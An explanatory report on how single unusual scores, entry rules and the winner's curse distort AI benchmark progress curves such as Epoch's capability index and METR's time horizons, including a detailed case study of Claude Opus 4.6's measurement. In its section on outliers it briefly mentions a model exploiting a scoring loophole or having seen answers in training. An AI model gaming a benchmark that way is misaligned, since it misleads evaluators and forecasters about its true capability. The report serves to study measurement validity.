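# Handling outlier models when tracing benchmark state-of-the-art progress over time

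## How a leaderboard becomes a progress curve

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside evaluators run AI models on it to compare them, and a leaderboard lists the models by score. The best score so far is the state of the art, or SOTA. Researchers plot SOTA scores against date, usually with a fitted trend line, and use the slope of this progress curve to estimate how fast AI is improving.

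Only a few models determine that slope. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had scores for about 230 models and fitted its two trend lines through 23 of them, the record-holders of their type. With so few points, a single unusual score can change a line's slope. That score may reflect a faulty measurement, cheating, or a real jump over earlier models, and whoever draws the curve has to decide whether to keep it.

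### Two measures that outlast single benchmarks

A single benchmark can rarely track progress for long. Weak models all score near 0% and strong ones near 100%, so it can only distinguish models that score in the middle range. Epoch AI puts the time to saturation at one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon both avoid this problem.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score for general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It resembles the statistics examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), an S-shaped curve that equals 50% when capability matches difficulty. Fitting the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together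 to the known scores puts every model on one scale, including models that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. It gives every other model a 90% interval relative to those two and requires at least four benchmark scores in the informative middle range. Epoch refits the index as data arrive, so an old model's score can move by a few points. Epoch AI's *FAQ* equates 5 ECI points, at the time of the index's launch, with roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

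The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human working time. The task length at which that curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon; for GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the figure describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model can work alone. The same page has warned since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable, because the suite held too few tasks of that length. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's newest update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,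 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), draws on tasks far longer than those in the original suite.

### From a list of scores to a fitted line

Each eligible model goes on the chart at its release date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, defines this as the day the developer first publicly announced the model. The progress curve is the running maximum, the highest score up to each date. It stays level while new models fall short and steps up when one sets a new best.

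The models at the steps are the record models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) defines "SOTA on release" as a score strictly higher than that of every earlier release, and describes this as the default in previous analyses by Epoch and METR. The fit excludes all other models, even one that missed the record by a tenth of a point. Epoch also tried fitting the staircase day by day and drawing straight lines between successive records, since several releases close together can otherwise look like a burst of progress.

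Then the analyst needs a vertical scale on which steady progress is a straight line. ECI scores can be plotted as they are, but time horizons need a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling takes up the same height. The choice of scale affects which models look unusual. Suppose five successive record models, equally spaced in time, have horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. A straight line fitted to the first four on an ordinary scale predicts 9.5 hours for the fifth, so 16 looks unusually high. On a logarithmic scale, the fifth model falls exactly on the line. No scale is definitive, however. The essay *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of a point and nobody can show that equal gaps in score are equal gaps in ability.

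The line usually comes from ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Because the distances are squared, a point four units from the line adds sixteen times as much to the sum as a point one unit away, so the line shifts towards distant points. On the ECI, the slope is in points per year. Epoch AI found a slope of 14 for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer and first appeared in September 2024, and 6 for non-reasoning models. On a logarithmic scale, the slope converts into a doubling time. If the natural logarithm of the horizon rises by b per year, the horizon doubles every 0.693/b years. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling every 212 days between 2019 and early 2025 (95% interval 171 to 249 days), or growth of about 3.3 times a year. A later post, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at about 10 times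 a year, or a doubling roughly every 110 days.

### What one wrong score does to the record

Overestimated and underestimated scores affect the running maximum differently. In a hypothetical example, six models, A to F, are released two months apart, and their true scores rise by exactly one point a month. Every model is scored correctly except D, whose score is five points too low in one case and five points too high in the other.

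| Model | Month | Correct score | If D scores 5 too low | If D scores 5 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 100, record | 100, record |
| B | 2 | 102 | 102, record | 102, record |
| C | 4 | 104 | 104, record | 104, record |
| D | 6 | 106 | 101, no record | 111, record |
| E | 8 | 108 | 108, record | 108, no record |
| F | 10 | 110 | 110, record | 110, no record |
| Slope through the records | | 12 points a year | 12 points a year | 21 points a year |

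A large error usually drops off the curve if it is too low but stays if it is too high. When D scores too low, it falls short of C's record, so the curve loses one data point and the slope stays at 12. When D scores too high, it enters the curve and keeps E and F off, even though their scores are correct and both models are better than D. This effect is called masking. At the true pace, no model can beat 111 until after month 11, so D's wrong score is the only evidence about the frontier for five months. Low errors can still distort the curve. If D had scored 105, one point too low, it would still have beaten C and pulled the line down a little. The first model on a curve also counts, however badly it scores.

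A record score can mask later models even when it is not a mistake. In Epoch AI's September data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, holds the record at 162.5, only half a point above the trend line. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 161.1 in July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 161.6 two weeks later. The 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so nobody can say with confidence which of the three is the most capable, yet the fit uses Fable 5 and excludes the other two.

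A real leap can mask other models' progress for much longer. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), while the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes GPT-4 as a genuine outlier at launch and gives a median stay at the top of about seven weeks since then. A successor now usually ends the masking fairly soon.

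### Outliers, influential models and their causes

An outlier is a model whose score is far from what the trend of the other models predicts, whatever the reason. An influential model is one whose removal noticeably changes the fitted trend. The two often coincide. In the last column of the table, D is both, because its score is 111 when the trend of the other five models predicts 106, and removing it lowers the slope from 21 to 12.

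An outlier doesn't always change the slope. Suppose the five-point overestimate had affected C instead of D. C would then stand at 109, above D and E, and the records would be A, B, C and F. The slope through those four is still 12 points a year. C is as much of an outlier as D was, but it sits near the middle of the period, so it raises the whole line by about a point without tilting it. A record far from the rest in time can also determine the slope without being an outlier. If all the other records fall within a few months of each other, a single model two years later almost entirely determines the slope, even if its score is unsurprising.

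A suspect model's distance from the trend line is a poor test if the model was included in the fit. With D at 111, least squares pulls the line up so far that D ends only 1.5 points above it, while the correctly scored C ends 2 points below. An analyst who removed the point furthest from the line would therefore remove C. It is better to compare the suspect with a line fitted only to the other models, after restoring any that the suspect had masked.

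A model can be an outlier for several reasons. A benchmark has a limited number of tasks, and a model may do well on those particular ones by chance. The result may be invalid, for instance because the model exploited a loophole in the scoring or had seen the answers in training. The model may also have used unusual resources, such as far more computation per question than other entries. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and the costlier GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day in April 2026, and in Epoch AI's data the Pro version scores 3 points higher, which equals about eleven weeks of progress at the current rate. The Pro score is valid, but some of the gap between it and an ordinary model's score comes from higher spending.

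The remaining causes are real advances, which take two forms. A one-off jump raises the level, but progress then continues at the old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate. The two look identical on the day of release because each produces one high point. They can also occur together. For example, Epoch AI concluded that reasoning models brought both a jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

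The latest record could likewise be a one-off or the start of a steeper climb, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. It lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026. Epoch's September trend line predicted about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval (the range in which the next record should fall nine times out of ten if the trend holds) of 164 to 174. That would put the model right at the upper edge. The comparison is rough because the index has shifted between editions. For example, GPT-4 is at 122 on Globaia's chart but 126 in Epoch's September data.

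### Why the slope matters

Forecasters extend these lines into the future, where small differences in slope produce large differences in the forecast. Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year in their original units, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, or about a fifth either way. Extending that trend three years to October 2028 and converting it into time horizons gave a central forecast of 17 weeks and a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks, a more than elevenfold spread.

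A single model can lead to an even more dramatic extrapolation. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated that if time horizons now doubled every month, seven doublings by the end of the year would take them from 87 hours to more than five years of one person's work. Its author thought this unlikely. Still, the calculation shows how much a forecast depends on whether we treat a high point as a faster trend or a one-time jump.

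These curves are widely read. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on Ramez Naam's website, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that such extrapolations greatly overstate the length of task AI can handle in real research work. If that is right, removing outliers would not fix the problem, because even a perfectly fitted line would describe the wrong kind of task.

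Safety policies also depend on the slope. Anthropic uses its own version of the index (the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks and uses a different scale from the public index) in evaluations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In November 2026, METR published an outside review of the company's pace, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's own earlier figure was 1.7, and METR attributed the difference to its inclusion of models that the company had not yet released. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.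 Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

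## Which models are allowed onto the curve

Analysts use entry rules to exclude most models from a progress curve before they look for outliers. These rules determine how many test results a model needs, where the curve starts, whether unreleased or unusually expensive models count, and whether a model has to set a record. They get less attention than deleting one suspicious score, but they can change the slope just as much.

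### Four ways to prepare the same scores

For its April 2026 report on whether AI progress had sped up, Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways and ran the same analysis on each version.

The default, "SOTA on release", keeps only models that set a record when they were released, so small or weak models can't lower the line, however many of them companies release. But it has no protection against masking, and it counts each record once, whether the record lasted a week or a year.

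"Named releases" keeps the mainline numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and drops their minor variants and all other developers' models. A model doesn't have to set a record, so good models released just after a better one return to the fit. The analyst has to decide what counts as a minor variant, and the rule would exclude any record set by a fourth company. It excludes no records for that reason in Epoch's September 2026 data, where the three companies hold all 23.

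"Daily max" has one data point for every day, equal to the best score available that day, so each model counts in proportion to its time at the top. OpenAI's o1 led for 104 days and contributes 104 points, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro contributes 16. This prevents a cluster of releases from dominating the fit, which matters because records come at very uneven intervals. GPT-4 led for a year, but The Decoder counted 17 changes at the top in little more than two years after that.

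The daily staircase also distorts the trend, because it stays flat between releases while developers continue to make progress. If the true pace is one point a month and a new record appears every six months, the staircase lags behind what developers can do by an average of three points. If a new record appears every month, the average lag is half a point. Switching from the slow schedule to the fast one would add 2.5 points of apparent progress even if the underlying pace never changed.

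"Daily interpolated" draws a straight line from each record to the next and reads off a value for every day. But no model ever had the scores in between, and an analyst can't fill them in until the next record arrives.

The six hypothetical models from the previous section show how differently the four versions handle one inaccurate score. The models' true scores rise by 12 points a year, but model D, in the middle of the series, scores five points too high.

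| Preparation | What enters the fit when D is too high | Slope if D is correct | Slope if D is 5 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTA on release | A, B, C and D | 12 | 21 |
| Named releases (assuming all six qualify) | All six models | 12 | 13 |
| Daily max, months 0 to 10 | One point per day, with D's score filling the last four months | 12 | 18 |
| Daily interpolated, up to the last record | One point per day on the lines from A to D | 12 | 20 |

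"Named releases" comes closest to the truth because it restores E and F. Both daily versions start from the list of record models, so they repeat D's error and still leave out E and F.

Epoch AI reports that its main conclusions held in all four versions. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. The agreement between versions makes it unlikely that crowded release dates or the record rule alone produced the result. But it is weaker evidence than four independent checks, because three of the versions share the same record-holders and all four share the same scores. Having hundreds of points doesn't give the daily versions more information, so Epoch tested how stable its results were by deleting a continuous tenth of the daily data at a time instead of single days.

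### How many scores a model needs

To qualify for the ECI, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after normalisation. Once it qualifies, all its scores count, including those near 0% or 100%. Epoch AI says the minimum is for stability and fairness. Without it, a model could take the record with a single lucky test.

The rule can delay the entry of the strongest models. A new leader may score above 90% on most older benchmarks, and those results don't count towards the four it needs. It may have to wait until it has results on four harder tests, while weaker models qualify easily.

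Passing the minimum doesn't guarantee a precise score either. In the September data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 143.8, with a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8. The upper end is well above the 150 scored by GPT-5, the leader at the time. The record rule uses only the central estimate, so Qwen3-Max stays off the curve.

Epoch AI uses a different threshold for single-domain indices, requiring scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the domain. Its cybersecurity index includes some models that have no general score. The same model can therefore set a record on one curve but not on another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads the general index with 166 and the mathematics index with 170, but its software engineering score of 164 is behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

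Analysts sometimes lower the minimum number of scores to get a longer history. In an analysis covering December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI accepted models from before 2023 with only three scores, although every model it placed at the frontier had at least four. That left 149 models, of which 17 set records. The extra data barely changed the ranking, with the largest move being Claude 3 Haiku's from 97th to 102nd place, and Epoch's conclusions were much the same without the older models. However, the overall scores of some added models are close to meaningless on their own. The interval for Meta's OPT-1.3B, for example, runs from 10 to 119.

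### Where the curve starts

The start date can have a much larger effect. In its September analysis, Epoch AI starts the line for non-reasoning models at GPT-4, which it judges to be the first frontier model in the data, although the data begin in January 2023. Meta's LLaMA-65B came out 18 days before GPT-4 and scored 109.7, against GPT-4's 126.2. No earlier model in the dataset beats LLaMA-65B, so a strict record rule would put it on the curve.

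In a least-squares fit to Epoch's published scores, adding that one point would raise the non-reasoning slope from 6.4 to 9.8 points a year. The reasoning-model slope of 14.2 would then be 1.4 times the non-reasoning slope instead of 2.2 times, and most of the apparent acceleration would disappear.

There is good outside evidence for Epoch's choice. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022, and in the Epoch AI analysis that reached back to 2021 it scored 118.6. LLaMA-65B was therefore about nine points behind the frontier on the day it appeared, and it only looks like a record because the dataset leaves out its predecessors. If the line starts at GPT-3.5 instead, the slope is about 5.9, close to the 6.4 that Epoch gets from GPT-4. (This calculation mixes scores from two editions of the index, so it is approximate.)

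Dividing the models into reasoning and non-reasoning groups also creates records that would not exist on a single curve. Epoch AI counts every model up to and including GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. Five of the ten non-reasoning records came out after o1-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model, and scored below the best reasoning model of their day. Without those five, the non-reasoning slope would be only 2.3 points a year, because GPT-4 was so far ahead at the start that the next four records added less than four points to its score.

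### Unreleased and expensive models

Many curves only include models that the public can use. This rule would remove much of the early frontier. The first three of the 17 records in Epoch AI's longer history are DeepMind's Gopher, Google's GLaM, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, and their developers released none of them.

The rule matters again because companies now use strong models internally before they release them. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers public models, while METR's review of Anthropic also counted unreleased ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Leaving out internal models makes a curve easier for outsiders to check, but the curve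 then measures what companies have released, which can lag behind what they have built.

The curve could also exclude models above a cost limit. Epoch AI's records include OpenAI's costlier Pro versions. The ordinary GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each beat every model released before them, but none is on the curve because a Pro version with a higher score came out on the same day. If we remove the five OpenAI Pro models from Epoch AI's list of reasoning records and restore these three, the slope falls from 14.2 to 13.2 points a year. A cost limit would therefore make progress look about 7% slower, far too little to cancel the acceleration.

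A benchmark can also fix the resources each model gets. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. It was the only one of Epoch AI's four measures on which progress had not sped up. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such a restricted setting. However, the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a change. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the acceleration on the other three measures came from using more computation.

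A model can be a low outlier because its test runs were cut off too early. METR limits the time and the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) in each run. Before publishing, it checks whether these limits were high enough, since otherwise the model's time horizon would partly reflect them.

### Gaps in coverage

A model can meet every rule and still be missing because nobody has tested it. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously, though it sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. METR publishes every estimate it is confident in once the model is public, whatever its reason for running the test.

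In May 2026 the page named three recent models without a time horizon: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Judging by Epoch's ECI scores, only GPT-5.5 was a plausible record. It scored 158.7, above the 156.5 of GPT-5.4, which METR had already measured, while the other two scored lower than GPT-5.4. Epoch's coverage has gaps too, as its September data contain no score for the early version of Mythos Preview that METR had added in May.

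Delays can have the same effect for a while. A METR evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks and sometimes much longer. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, six days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. METR added Opus 4.5 to the chart on 19 December but Gemini 3 Pro only on 3 February. For more than six weeks, readers of the chart could not tell whether the slightly older Gemini model had already done better than Opus 4.5.

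*How to game the METR plot* argues more broadly that METR mostly adds models it expects to push the frontier, and that this, together with the way METR fits its success curves, makes a steady exponential trend almost inevitable. The point about selection is only partly right. METR's list also includes models that were clearly behind, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which METR added on the same day as the much stronger GPT-5. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that when METR re-estimated its horizons with new tasks, it skipped 19 of 33 models, some of them because they had been far from the frontier at release. Skipping weak models does little harm because the curve would drop them anyway, but the curve could miss an advance if METR skips a model that unexpectedly leads.

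The ECI has a similar bias. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch staff note that they prioritize frontier models and cover smaller ones less evenly. This suits a curve that tracks record scores but makes the data less useful for estimating how typical models have improved.

Merging different versions of a model can create a false record and hide a real one. Epoch's longer history has a single entry for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024 with a score of 132.3. The Epoch AI data from September 2026 splits it into a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. The single entry seems to combine the later version's score with the earlier version's date. That kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130 in June 2024, off the older curve, though it is a record in the newer data.

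### Thousands of leaderboards at once

Entry rules matter even more when there are too many benchmarks to inspect by hand. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) traced progress on 3,765 benchmarks for computer vision and language processing, using data from Papers With Code, then the largest central collection of benchmark results.

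Because the benchmarks used different scales, the team converted every new record into a relative improvement:

r_i = (R_i − R_(i−1)) / (M − A)

R_i is the new record and R_(i−1) is the one before it. A, the anchor, is the first result on the benchmark, and M is the last and highest. Suppose the records on a benchmark are 60, 70, 75 and 80. The total gain is 20 points, so the three improvements, as shares of that gain, are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The shares always add up to 1, so they can be used to compare the timing of progress across very different tests, but not its size. A benchmark that rose from 98% to 99% gets the same total as one that rose from 10% to 90%.

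The formula is also sensitive to a wrong final score. If the last result in the example were mistakenly recorded as 100 instead of 80, the improvements would become 0.25, 0.125 and 0.625. The error would create a large jump at the end and halve the two genuine improvements before it.

Ott and colleagues mapped only benchmarks that had results from at least three different points in time. This left 1,935 benchmarks, or 51%. The rest had too little history to show a trend, so the maps leave out the many benchmarks that never caught on. Where one task had several results in the same month, the team kept only the highest. To group curves by shape, the team required at least five records over at least a year, which 654 benchmarks had. The largest group grew steadily, a second flattened early, and the smallest stagnated before a sudden burst.

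Some of those bursts may come from missing data. Ott and colleagues estimated that Papers With Code held about a third of all papers with record results. They took 20 datasets, read a random sample of 365 papers that cited them and found 14 with new records. Scaled up, this implied about 291 such papers, while the site had 95. Because the estimate rests on only 14 cases, sampling error means the site's share could be anything from about a fifth to a little over half. Even at the top of that range, many records were missing. If the 70 is missing from the example above, the climb from 60 to 75 becomes one jump of 0.75, and gradual progress looks like a breakthrough. A missing record can also cause a later, weaker result to be counted as a record when it never was one.

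Papers With Code no longer fills such gaps. Meta, which owned the site, shut it down in July 2025.

### Fixed rules or expert judgement

The main argument for fixing entry rules in advance is that an analyst who has already seen the line can usually find a respectable reason for the version they prefer, even when acting in good faith. For example, Epoch AI's decision to start at GPT-4 makes the older trend flatter and the acceleration larger. Epoch did limit its own discretion elsewhere by deciding in advance to judge its fitted curves mainly by how well they predicted the following six months, so it couldn't pick whichever period gave the neatest result.

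After METR expanded its task set, the estimated trend became somewhat steeper. METR attributed this partly to having updated the tasks without rigid selection criteria. It thought the new set was better overall, but the new set also measured something slightly different.

The case for judgement is that rules go out of date. A rule written in early 2023 would not have covered Pro versions or a separate line for reasoning models. Rules can also give plainly wrong answers, as the strict record rule does with LLaMA-65B. Even METR's uniform publication policy relies on judgement, because someone has to decide when an estimate is good enough to publish.

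The LLaMA-65B case suggests a workable compromise in which analysts set the rules first and then allow exceptions for reasons that someone could check without seeing the trend line. Analysts can leave out LLaMA-65B because GPT-3.5 was already better a year earlier, a reason that would hold even if the exclusion made the acceleration look smaller. They can't leave out a model just because it sits too far from the line, since the same argument would remove every real leap. When an exception changes the slope as much as this one does, readers need to see the slope with and without it.

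## Why record scores tend to be too high

Even with good entry rules, picking out the top score biases the record upward. Every score contains some error, because a benchmark has a limited number of tasks and a model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. When several models are about equally good, the one that sets the record is probably one whose score was raised by error. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize. It can happen without any cheating by the developer or mistake by the evaluator.

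### The best of several noisy scores

Suppose n equally able models have the same true score μ, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The expected value of the highest score is then

E(best) = μ + σ × m(n), with m(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here φ is the standard normal density, Φ is its cumulative distribution, and m(n) is the average maximum of n standard normal draws. For five models, m is 1.163. If all five have a true score of 150 and σ is 1.5, the highest measured score will average 150 + 1.5 × 1.163, or about 151.7. Each score is unbiased, so the extra 1.7 points come entirely from choosing the highest. A σ of this size is realistic for the ECI, where the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 implies a standard deviation of about 2.

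| Equally able models | m(n) | Expected best score (true score 150, σ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 150.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 150.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 151.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 152.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 152.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 153.4 |

If the number of competitors stays the same, the bias raises the whole progress curve without changing its slope, but if the number changes, the slope does too. Suppose two equally good models compete for the record each quarter at the start of a period, and ten do so two years later. The expected bias rises from 0.8 to 2.3 points, which adds about 0.7 points a year to the slope. That is about 5% of the ECI's current slope of 14 points a year, but more than 10% of the older slope of 6. Even if AI stopped improving, the running maximum would keep rising as developers released more models of the same quality.

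Real progress makes the bias smaller, because a clearly better model can set a record without a lucky score. If a model is truly 1.2 points better than the previous record-holder (about a month's progress on the ECI), and σ is still 1.5 for both, it has a 71% chance of scoring higher. When it does, its score is about 0.5 points too high on average.

Errors that all the models share also matter less. If a benchmark contains many tasks that suit current models, all their scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. When a share ρ of the error variance is common to all models, the bias shrinks to σ × √(1 − ρ) × m(n). With ρ at one half, the five models' expected best score is 151.2 instead of 151.7. METR (2026) likewise notes, in a January piece on the limitations of its time horizon measure, that models' results are correlated, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than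 the separate error bars suggest.

### Why errors are largest at the frontier

A task is most informative about a model when the outcome is uncertain. Tasks that a model always passes only put a lower limit on its ability, and evaluators need harder tasks to find the upper limit. Benchmarks have the fewest tasks at that difficulty because hard tasks are expensive to build and nobody needed them while models were weaker.

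METR's task suite had this problem even after *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded it from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The expansion narrowed the intervals for the strongest models, but no task was longer than about 30 hours. METR also knows less about its long tasks because, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, their human completion times are more often estimates than measurements.

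According to the January note, the 95% interval usually spans about a factor of two in each direction, and is wider for the newest models. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It was unclear, according to the note, whether the true value was closer to 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

On a logarithmic scale, the winner's curse multiplies a score instead of adding to it. If five equally able models each had an independent twofold error, the highest score would typically be about 50% too high. If half the error variance were shared, it would be about a third too high. With independent fourfold errors, it would be more than twice its true value. So if the errors widen as models approach the end of the test, the curve bends upwards, even if the number of competitors and the true rate of progress stay the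 same.

### The measurement of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR first estimated its time horizon at about 14.5 hours. Aigazine reported an interval of six to nearly 98 hours. In March, METR corrected a mistake and lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes. Cotra gives the corrected interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The 66-hour upper limit is more than twice as long as any task in the suite.

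METR examined the estimate in a detailed METR note that month. Each model attempts every task several times, typically eight, and the fitted curve gives its chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

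The mistake was in the regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted parameters from becoming extreme. METR's penalty discouraged high values of β, the slope, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Most of the data for a strong model come from tasks shorter than its horizon, and a curve that falls more slowly from those tasks reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less, so the error had also made recent progress look a little faster than it was.

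Even the corrected curve for Opus 4.6 is very shallow. The note's figures imply an 80% time horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon, which makes the slope β about 0.6. On this curve, the model would have a 37% chance of completing a 30-hour task. The suite has no tasks long enough to show where the model stops succeeding. The shallow slope also makes the horizon estimate sensitive to small errors in the success rate. If a model solves half of the 31 longest tasks, and each counts as a single pass or failure, the standard error is 9 percentage points. At this slope, a 9-point change in the success rate corresponds to almost a twofold change in the horizon.

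Failures on very easy tasks can also flatten the curve. The logistic formula predicts near-certain success on tasks that take a few seconds or minutes, so a few careless failures there push the fit towards a lower β. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

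The choice of tasks had a bigger effect. About 15% of the suite is public. Removing those tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%, but it cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few public tasks about optimising machine-learning code, including one that Opus 4.6 always solved and Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR thinks the high scores are legitimate, because Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at optimisation. It suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

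| Version of the analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| First estimate, with the regularization mistake | about 14h 30m |
| Corrected estimate | 11h 59m |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9h |
| Same β for all models | about 8h 20m |
| Adjusted for noisy task lengths | 7h 38m |
| Private tasks only | 7h 11m |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noisy task lengths | 5h 20m |

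METR also tried about a dozen other ways to fit the success rates, from different S-shaped curves to a simple rolling average. The estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. To compare the fits, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the model's results on it. The version with a single β for all models predicted best. METR's figures imply that this version's estimate for Opus 4.6 is about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% below the published estimate.

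Task lengths are also subject to a winner's curse. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Many of the tasks listed as longest are therefore likely to have overestimated lengths, and a model that solves them gets too much credit. To gauge the effect, METR added further noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that correcting for the noise might lower the frontier horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. Capping all tasks at eight hours lowered recent horizons by 10–15%.

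Almost all the plausible changes to the analysis lowered the estimate, so 12 hours was probably on the high side. But the resulting estimates mostly stayed within the published interval, and METR still thought the selection of tasks added more uncertainty than the analysis did. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that one task more or less could have moved the original estimate of 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20. METR later called its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, but even the 14.5-hour estimate is below that threshold.

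Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally either, but still concluded that AI had advanced faster than expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 had been 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15. A model at roughly 12 hours in February made that forecast look much too conservative. Even at 8 hours, the model would have been well ahead of Opus 4.5, which METR had measured at about 5 hours.

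### Fourteen tasks and six years of models

Critics raised the small-sample problem before Opus 4.6 appeared. They pointed out that the record time horizon had moved through the one-to-four-hour range during 2025, and that METR's suite had only 14 tasks in that range. If a model passes half of 14 tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is 13 percentage points. One or two extra successes could visibly change its horizon, and a developer could, even unintentionally, improve its result by training on similar problems.

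In its January note, METR acknowledges that the suite had too few tasks longer than two hours, but argues that the long-run slope matters more than any single model's horizon. The original trend covered about six years and ten doublings, so a twofold error in the last model's horizon amounts to one doubling in ten. The task lengths in the suite also span a factor of roughly 10,000, which is far larger than the errors in individual lengths. Kwa and colleagues found that growth between 2023 and 2025, measured without the shortest tasks, was within 11% of the rate for the whole period since 2019.

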